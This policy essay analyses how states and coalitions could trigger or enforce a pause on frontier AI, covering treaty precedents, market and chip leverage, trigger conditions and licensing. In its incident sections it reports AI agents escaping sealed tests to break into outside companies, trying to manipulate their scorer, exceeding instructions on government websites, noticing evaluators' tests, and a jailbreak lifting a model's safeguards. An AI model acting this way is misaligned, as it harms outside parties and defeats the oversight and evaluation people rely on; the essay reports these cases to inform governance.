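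According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version, since a company can lose control of a model that has nothing to do with the military.

In the interview Reuters reported, Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was running or whether officials had exchanged any testing methods. So the most the Shenzhen meeting clearly added was an unwritten promise about weapons, and each side can decide which operations count as "major". The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

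### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Two earlier campaigns to restrict weapons began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but ended very differently. The convention is a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus.

In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a full ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Austria drafted the text, and governments negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide when they could not reach consensus. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, and the other governments refused. Because the United States could not block the treaty, it stayed out, as did China and Russia. That December, 122 countries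 signed, and more than 160 eventually joined.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator's decision, started in Geneva in 2014. The participating states created a formal group of experts and adopted some guiding principles, but any one of them could block treaty negotiations. In December 2024, most countries (166) voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that arranged more consultations in New York. In September 2026, at a New York forum that Brakel's institute co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still asking governments to begin negotiations.

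The landmine campaign succeeded partly because its leaders left a forum in Geneva where one state could block a decision. They also had a deadline, a draft treaty and a simple demand. The September Call does not yet have any of those three. Its signatories could appoint two countries to draft a treaty on incident reporting and capability thresholds, set a date for signing it and settle disputes by majority vote. Norway has experience running such a process because it hosted the landmine negotiations in 1997. The G20 looks more like the Geneva forum, because a single reluctant member can hold up the rest.

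But it was easier to proceed without the reluctant states on landmines than it would be on AGI. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers and children, whatever the United States does. A treaty can also influence countries that never join, and the United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. An AGI treaty without the United States and China would exclude the countries where the leading developers work, so its members would still face most of the risk they had signed it to prevent.

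Even the landmine ban has lost members because a dangerous neighbour stayed outside it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September Call, had left the landmine treaty by early 2026, as had Lithuania and Poland. They feared Russia, which had never joined.

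## What influence does a state without a leading AI developer have?

In June 2026, AI policy writers, advisers and advocates met privately at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. One adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause. The adviser thought Canada lacked the leverage to make such a call and needed a coalition of middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight but no leading AI developer.

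BetaKit attended on condition that it named no participants. Several participants thought a coalition could create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke on the record by video, argued that Canada has a lot to gain from AI but a lot to lose if others use it unsafely, maliciously or to dominate Canada economically. This is a reason for Canada to want safety, but it doesn't show how Canada could get it. Another participant, recently back from California, said staff at frontier companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they doubted the US government's good faith. This account is second-hand, but it suggests a coalition would have some sympathizers inside the companies.

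The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If every country except the United States and China switched off its AI chips, about 90% of the world's capacity would keep running. The think tank Chatham House (2026) expects the gap to keep widening. A middle power's influence therefore has to come from things that American and Chinese developers need from it.

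### Access to markets

A coalition of states could require developers to test before release and undergo independent audits as a condition of selling to its citizens and companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed this in October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They see India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as possible participants.

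Most of these countries would need new laws first. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

Researchers disagree about whether EU rules would change how companies build models. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two systems, a pattern called the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would be expensive. The findings of independent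 evaluations should mostly apply outside the EU too, because a dangerous capability found in a model sold in Paris is also present in the same model sold in Texas.

Enforcement is the harder problem. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects that when an EU rule seriously burdens a developer, the developer will ask the US administration for help and the EU will back down. He also thinks such rules worked best when few politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer the case for AI.

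### What would developers lose?

If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia banned developers from selling models without independent evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to comply or lose every customer there.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the US share of Anthropic's 2025 sales at nearly two-thirds. The estimate below needs three assumptions:

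- Anthropic still earns about a third of its revenue outside the United States.
- OpenAI's revenue has the same split.
- The coalition accounts for two-thirds of the revenue from outside the United States. This is a guess. Its members produce about half of the economic output outside the United States and China, but richer customers probably buy more AI.

| Quarterly revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
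|---|---|---|
| Total | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Outside the United States | $5.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Lost if the coalition's share of that is half | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Lost if it is two-thirds | $3.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Lost if it is four-fifths | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion |

Under the middle assumption, the two companies would lose about $6 billion a quarter, or 22% of their revenue. The loss could well be smaller, because a developer short of computing power could sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. Some multinational companies would also buy access through their American offices.

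Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported a much higher figure, nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude being outside the United States, but this measures use rather than revenue. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and most of the rest came from customers who pay by usage.

Losing 22% of revenue would be far worse for a developer than accepting an evaluator. Both companies already promised in the Paris call to make independent evaluation easier, so they would probably comply.

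The same threat would be much less effective if the coalition demanded a pause. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and at that rate the company would make up the loss in about two months. It also has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which the company claims it will lose to its rivals. Anthropic would probably rather give up the coalition's customers than be the only developer to stop training.

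The coalition would be harmed too. Mint puts world output at $118 trillion, and the coalition's members produce roughly 30% of it. If losing the best American models cut their output by just 0.1%, they would lose about $35 billion a year, compared with $24 billion for the two developers. Their companies and governments would also have to defend themselves against cyberattacks without those models.

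The United States could respond with tariffs, or it could cut off access first, as it did with two Anthropic models in a June order. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* cites that order as evidence that Washington can act "at executive speed" without a general AI law. Washington also reportedly wants to test new models before its allies do, which could stop a developer from meeting the coalition's requirements on time. The coalition could avoid that conflict by accepting results from any qualified independent evaluator, including an American one.

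### Chipmaking equipment and components

Developers depend on a few foreign suppliers for their chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys mirrors for them from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips themselves. Anthropic's prospectus lists this reliance on Taiwan among its risks, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

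Any of these governments could require export licences and attach safety conditions to them. If the Netherlands stopped shipping chipmaking machines, existing factories would keep making chips, and developers might not notice for a year or more. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, or South Korea stopped shipping memory, new data centres could run short within months. But none of these steps would affect the chips that developers already have. A company could finish its current training run and keep automating its research, so an embargo would limit growth in computing power without producing a pause.

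The Netherlands has for years refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, which is a partial precedent. But it did so at Washington's urging, and nobody has tried anything similar against the United States. ASML's machines contain light sources made in San Diego, and US export rules can apply to foreign products made with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks a government might do it if the next few years went badly enough. These states might survive a short, joint refusal to license new exports, but probably not a long embargo.

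Forethought, a research organization, proposes that allies use the same leverage to bargain with the United States. They would keep supplying chips if it guaranteed them access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms that American companies get, and threaten to supply China instead if it refused. This might win them access, but it makes little sense for a coalition that wants everyone to slow down, because carrying out the threat would speed up Chinese development.

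States without a leading AI developer would be most useful if the United States and China had already agreed to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Tracking is much easier if the countries that make the chips record where each one goes.

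### Data-centre sites and energy

States with cheap electricity, spare land or cool climates, such as Canada, Norway, France and the Gulf states, can attach conditions when a developer wants to build a data centre there. Chatham House recommends that middle powers use their location, energy and market access to secure infrastructure investment, and put the terms in formal agreements. A host state could require notice of large training runs, admit inspectors and reserve the right to stop frontier training on the site during a joint pause.

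The amounts of power are modest compared with what developers need. *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change* (Wasif, 2026) cites Hydro-Québec's projection that data centres will need an extra 4.1 terawatt-hours by 2032. If that is an annual figure, it equals about 470 megawatts of continuous power. By early 2026, Anthropic alone had commitments covering 3.5 gigawatts, more than seven times as much. Even Quebec's data centres would compete with homes and factories for electricity, and elsewhere in Canada the rush to power data centres is adding to pressure for gas-fired generation.

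A developer that dislikes a host state's conditions can go elsewhere before construction begins. The host has more leverage once the data centre is full of expensive chips, but if it changes the terms then, it will struggle to attract another developer. The United States can also restrict chip exports to the host. Site conditions therefore work best when several likely hosts agree on them in advance, and they are more useful for verifying limits than for forcing developers to accept them.

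### Research talent

Britain, Canada, France and India train many researchers whom frontier companies want, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A democracy can't decently stop researchers from emigrating, and American companies can usually outbid its universities, but it can encourage them to stay by funding safety research and computing power. Tighter US immigration rules may also help these countries keep researchers, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such rules could make recruiting harder.

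Governments have more direct authority over offices on their own territory. They can protect employees who report dangerous practices, even when the dangerous work happens in California, and they can require licenses for frontier research done locally. If a government's demands were too strict, a company could move the work to another country, so local AI researchers mostly give a state information and expertise. These are useful because a coalition that demands independent evaluation needs people who can carry it out.

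### Diplomatic brokering

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can mediate between great powers that can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. The middle powers could certify compliance and translate between regulatory systems. Singapore or Switzerland, for instance, could host a team that examines American and Chinese test results without passing one side's secrets to the other.

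Brokering demands little of a state compared with an embargo, and it might help produce a real pause. But either great power can stop it by declining to take part. A state that has just threatened to cut off one side's chips would also be a poor choice as a neutral inspector, so a coalition would do well to leave brokering to countries that stay out of any embargo.

### Proposals for an agreement on superintelligence

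MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China leading. Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI have proposed a way for middle powers to begin without them:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If an outside state pursues increasingly dangerous research, members respond together, moving from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation.
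3. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The six-member coalition in the market example would easily meet the economic threshold but has only about 9% of the world's population, though adding India would bring it above 20%.

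Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Every coalition member would be tempted to defect, since Washington could offer any of them trade or protection to leave. The proposal also acknowledges that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The coalition would then have to choose between giving up and attacking a nuclear-armed state, and very few parliaments would ratify a treaty that might require such an attack.

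Other proposals would strengthen middle powers without trying to halt AI development. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers" pool their resources to reach the frontier themselves. This could give them a place in negotiations, but it would also add another developer that has to agree to any pause. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small partnerships whose members have complementary strengths. Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development and instead prepare for its effects, for example by building defences against misuse.

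His advice is sensible for a government that can do only one thing, but most can both pass a law on evaluation and improve their cyber defences.

### Which means could support a pause?

Market access is the best means of winning safety rules such as independent evaluation and incident reporting, because developers can comply at little cost and keep their customers. States could also support these demands by attaching conditions to data-centre sites and local research. None of these measures is likely to win a full pause by itself. Chip supply could put more pressure on the United States, but it works slowly, and the states that control it have the most to lose. If the two leading powers wanted a pause, chip suppliers and neutral brokers could do much to make it enforceable.

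Chatham House thinks international coordination is close to impossible today and that states should prepare to pursue it after a crisis. Middle powers could prepare by passing a market-access law now, with a clause that takes effect if they jointly call for a pause. The clause would close their markets to frontier models trained after that call until the pause ended. Developers could still train such models but would lose perhaps a fifth of their revenue from them. If Carney called for a pause with such a law and five partners behind him, companies would at least have to weigh that loss before ignoring him.

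## Which events or findings could lead a state to call for a pause?

A market-access law with a pause clause has no effect until a government calls for a pause. Governments have said very little about what would lead them to do so, but researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed many trigger conditions, which are events or findings that a state names in advance as grounds for a pause. Most proposals use one of four: an AI system reaches a dangerous capability, a serious incident occurs, developers can't show that people can control a system, or other states agree to stop too. A government could also set a deadline for a licensing law or an international agreement to be in force, and call for a pause if the deadline is missed.

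| Trigger | Who would make the finding | Evidence | How it could fire wrongly | How it could fire too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate AI research, or greatly helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons | An AI security institute or licensed auditor | Tests of the model; for research, the developer's internal records | A test overstates what the model can do outside the laboratory | The developer uses the model internally for months before outsiders test it |
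| Serious incident | The victim, the developer or a government investigator | Logs and traces left on the attacked systems | Investigators blame an AI system for an attack that people directed | The developer discloses the incident months later, or the first serious one is irreversible |
| No proof of control | A regulator | The developer's safety argument, checked by outsiders | The regulator demands proof that no developer could give | The argument is persuasive but mistaken |
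| Other states agree to stop | Foreign ministries and intelligence services | A signed agreement and some means of checking it | A partner signs and keeps training in secret | Every state waits for the others |
| Missed deadline | Parliament or a minister | The law or agreement is not in force | Legislators are a week from finishing | AI advances faster than expected when legislators chose the date |

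An agreement to stop and a missed deadline depend on diplomats and legislators. The other three require someone to judge evidence about AI systems, and one of the more detailed plans for doing so dates from 2023.

### Coordinated pausing, by companies or by governments

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a failed test should be the trigger. Their scheme has five steps:

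1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same activities.
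4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that the model failed.

Under this scheme, developers would pause only when a model failed a test, and they wouldn't resume just because a set time had passed. The moratorium that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023, by contrast, had a fixed length of six months. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett don't propose how dangerous a model's capabilities must be for it to fail, and they describe setting that level as among the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme.

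If governments ran the scheme, the law would require developers to hire an outside auditor and report every failure to a regulator. The regulator would alert other developers, supervise the investigation, fine companies that didn't comply and decide when work could resume. A developer that breaks a private agreement can pay the penalty and keep training, whereas a regulator has stronger means of making it stop. Voters would also have some influence over the decision, as they should if the danger is to the public.

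A regulator would also reduce the risk of gaming. Alaga and Schuett worry that the leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, or that one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. This would be harder if an official made the finding, though companies would still try to influence the tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a government power to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

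Government control has its own problems. Legislation takes time, companies lobby for weaker tests, and a government that wants its AI industry to outcompete others may prefer a lenient regulator. National authority also makes the third step harder. A contract can cover developers in several countries, but a British regulator that learns of a failure can only ask a Californian company to stop.

### How close to takeover is too close?

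Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival. Barten (2024) argued in *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It’s Too Late*, published that May, that governments must firmly require a pause when AI reaches "near-takeover levels", meaning it could almost take power from people. In his view, there was no known way to make such a system reliably safe or to defend against one that could, for example, persuade military staff to share the credentials for nuclear weapons. He thought governments could enforce a pause in the short run because only a few large companies could afford the leading training runs, but that better chips and algorithms would eventually make enforcement harder.

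This trigger is appealing because people could keep the benefits of AI until the danger was close, but it is difficult to know when that point has come. In a later essay, published in Time after the 2024 US election, Barten's organization proposed that AI safety institutes make that judgment. The United States, China and other signatories of a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. A developer could still build a general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which is the level people accept for nuclear reactors, according to the essay.

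That limit is extremely strict by the standards of this debate. The AI Futures Project's example of a ceiling is a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, or about 11% a year, which is more than 5,000 times as high. Both figures also look more precise than any current estimate could be. Reactor engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that try to escape control.

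Institutes may be the best available judges, but if the trigger applies only when a system is nearly capable of takeover, they would have to recognize the danger when it is hardest to see. An agent has already worked out that AISI was testing it, and a system that close to takeover would presumably be better at this and might behave well until the test was over. A government can set the trigger earlier, but it will then stop more systems that would have been harmless.

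### Capability together with proof of control

A trigger for a pause works better if it considers a model's dangerous capabilities together with whether its developer can prove the model is under control. A model that can find flaws in almost any software is alarming if anyone can download it, but less so if its developer can show that only defenders have access and that it stays within its instructions.

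According to The Decoder, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called in June 2026 for outsiders to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. It also called for a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. By November, Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the approach as a series of checkpoints at which a developer must provide evidence of specific safety properties before continuing.

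Regulators still have to decide what counts as adequate evidence. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Zvi calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Given the same test results, a regulator who agreed with Zvi would stop training runs that a regulator who agreed with Amodei would allow.

A pause threshold based on automated research is particularly hard to set. If a government had promised to call for a pause once AI doubled the pace of a company's progress, officials would have had to argue about whether Anthropic was close enough, since METR's figure for the company was nearly double, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

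Cyberattack thresholds are easier to test but can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest test the first time the institute used it, so a trigger tied to that test would have been met before anyone knew much about what the result meant. Biological capability raises another problem, because evaluators look for it by trying to elicit it. Alaga and Schuett compare some of these tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

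### What companies did with their own triggers

Anthropic adopted its own trigger for a pause in 2023, when it set limits for its models and promised to halt potentially dangerous work. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company explained that policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety.

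The exception is large because rivals are only a few months apart, so Anthropic would often lack the lead that the new policy requires. The usual objection to a unilateral pause supports the change, but Anthropic could have raised that objection in 2023. A promise to stop is also worth little if the company withdraws it once competitors catch up.

Anthropic then delayed its next training run in November, though Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This condition is a kind of trigger, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and outsiders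 can't test it.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organizations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

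A restricted release may well have been the right response to a model whose main danger was misuse by customers. It would be much less useful against a model that its developer couldn't control. Governments also can't infer from a trigger's name what will happen when a model meets it. For example, someone who heard in 2025 that a model had reached a "Critical" level might have expected the company to shelve it.

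### Summer 2026 as a test of the incident trigger

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on a sealed-off cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download and had nothing to do with the test. The agents also tried to manipulate the system that scored them. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack caused little tangible damage. Hugging Face detected it about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

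Other developers then found similar cases:

- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations. Staff had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August, it emerged that Meta's Muse had hacked another company. Meta said that a mistake in setting up a test had given the model internet access.
- On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test. It disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

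KTVU lists these cases, along with an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The evaluator Transluce thought the agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. If Canada had promised to call for a pause after any attack by a frontier developer's agents, ministers would have had to decide whether the resemblance was enough to call for one.

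OpenAI stopped training after the July attack and again in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the agents in one case found developer keys that gave access to Education Department data, but they collected only public information. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. It also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

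Governments mostly responded with inquiries, statements and talks, including the September Call, the Security Council session and the US-China incident channel. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that leading US technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating leading developers, but had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

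No government is known to have ordered any of these companies to stop training, or even to stop the tests in which the breaches happened. Ministers had some excuse, since the attacks were over by the time they heard about them, the damage was small, and OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. Many governments also had no legal power to order a stop and no frontier developer within their jurisdiction.

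The summer's events suggest that an incident won't lead to a pause by default, even when AI systems break into outside companies and the developer learns of it a week late. They don't show that governments ignore their own triggers, because no government had promised to act on such an incident. In November, Britain put loss of control at the centre of its G20 plans. Campaigners who expect a "warning shot" to change policy might reasonably cite this as a delayed response, although the plans don't mention a pause.

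### The order in June

The closest thing to a state-ordered stop in 2026 was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order came a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had yet reported a comparable breach. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls in this way.

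Anthropic thought the jailbreak should not have triggered the directive. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other companies' models would do without any jailbreak. It also said that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a standard that any jailbreak violates would indeed rule out every model.

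The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. He explained that the government had wanted to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from either statement what would lead to such an order or how to get one lifted.

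The order also affected people to whom the US government isn't accountable. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the order had hit British customers as well as American ones and raised questions about his country's technological sovereignty. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that, around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

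In June the United States acted within days on a jailbreak that had caused no reported harm, but in July it ordered nothing after an attack on a real company. The law probably explains part of the difference. Export controls let the government decide which foreigners may use a model, but they are poorly suited to cases where a company loses control of its own agents at home. The administration also worried more about foreign access to American AI than about the pace of its development, so it responded to the danger it already had in mind.

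### Fix the triggers in advance, or decide at the time?

The best argument for fixed triggers is that the pressure to continue is greatest when stopping matters most. A model that can automate AI research is dangerous, but it is very valuable to the company and country that have it. Anthropic wrote in June that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continues during a pause could take the lead. A government that has promised in advance to act on a specific finding will at least have to explain itself if it changes its mind. Fixed triggers also protect developers from arbitrary orders. After the June order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

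The best argument for relying on judgement rather than fixed triggers is that nobody knows which finding will matter. In 2023, people drawing up triggers mostly listed capabilities, and few would have thought to include a swarm of agents attacking an unrelated company to learn how its own test is scored. Developers can also train a model to pass a known test while it remains dangerous. And a rule that forces a pause over something harmless will make the next warning less credible, a problem Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf.

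A proposal from California combines a fixed procedure with officials' judgement of the evidence. In a report published on 16 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration suggested that state officials should be able to halt a model immediately if compelling evidence showed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed and then investigate what had happened, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California's legislature hasn't approved the power, and the word "imminent" would probably exclude a gradual acceleration of AI research.

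Either approach requires the ability to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary technical, legal and institutional infrastructure an "Off Switch", and argue that countries should build it before they agree on whether to use it. They want an eventual worldwide halt, but think that people who doubt AI will escape control should still want the switch for other emergencies, such as terrorism. The main objection is that a government could misuse the switch, and companies that remember the June order will take that concern seriously. Court review would help prevent misuse. The Federation of American Scientists found in January that the United States had no robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create systemic risks.

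A sensible compromise is to fix what starts a short stop and use judgement to decide whether to extend it. For the annex to the model position described earlier, a government might list findings like these, with illustrative numbers:

1. Two national institutes find that an AI system can carry out nearly all the work of designing its successor without human help.
2. A frontier developer's agents attack outsiders, and the developer takes more than 48 hours to notice.
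3. A developer refuses assessors the access they need to judge whether people can shut its newest model down.

The finding about unnoticed attacks would have applied to OpenAI in July and apparently also to Anthropic, which found its breaches only by searching old test runs. Google's case is less clear, because it may have known about the break-ins long before it disclosed them. A government with this annex would therefore have called for a joint pause by early August. The call would hardly have looked extreme, since OpenAI had already stopped some training on its own. Anthropic and Google would probably have objected that nobody had been seriously harmed.

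## When does the lack of licensing or international governance justify a pause?

A government could call for a pause before any model fails a test or attacks anyone, on the ground that nobody is yet able to oversee what developers are about to build. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers should not build some AI systems without effective oversight.
2. Effective oversight takes a known minimum time to set up.
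3. Developers may be able to build such systems sooner than that.
4. So they should stop developing those systems until the oversight exists.

Campaigners usually ask for licensing and a pause separately. In September Aguirre listed licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement as two demands, and the AIGS white paper discusses a global pause without tying it to a lack of licensing. Tying the two together has the advantage that everyone knows what would end the pause.

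### Should some systems wait for oversight?

The strongest objection to the first step is that most technologies come into use before they are regulated. People drove cars for decades before most countries had driving tests, and courts compensated victims in the meantime. It is also hard to say in advance which AI systems need oversight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined the harms or the level of risk that the country would accept.

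Learning from accidents only works if people can recover from them. Tessari L'Allié compares building AGI to building a spaceship, except that "all of humanity will be on the first test flight". This is a good reply only for systems whose first serious failure could be permanent, such as an AI that designs its own successors without human help. It doesn't justify making a customer service chatbot wait for a regulator's approval. A regulator that doesn't know where the danger starts can set its threshold low and approve most applications quickly.

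Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. If oversight is "effective" only when it produces such a guarantee, probably no company could meet the standard, and the argument becomes one for prohibition. A licensing system would meet a more workable standard, which is that someone other than the developer can see the evidence, refuse permission and later withdraw it.

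### How a licence would work

No country has built a complete licensing system for frontier AI, so some of the steps below come from other industries.

A licensing law first has to define who needs a licence. It could set a threshold in computing power, which is easy to estimate before training begins, but the right threshold changes as algorithms improve. Some American proposals use revenue or spending instead. Anthropic's framework, as summarised by the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. For a training licence, spending is a better test than revenue because a well-funded new company may have no customers.

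The developer applies for a license before training starts. The application describes the model's planned size and expected capabilities, how the developer will secure it, and what the developer plans to use it for internally.

The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action*, its 2024 recommendations to the US Senate, puts the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a decision about training has to rest on predictions from smaller models and on the company's security and shutdown arrangements. A second decision, before the company uses or releases the finished model, can rest on tests. American nuclear regulators similarly traditionally required one permit to construct a reactor and another to operate it.

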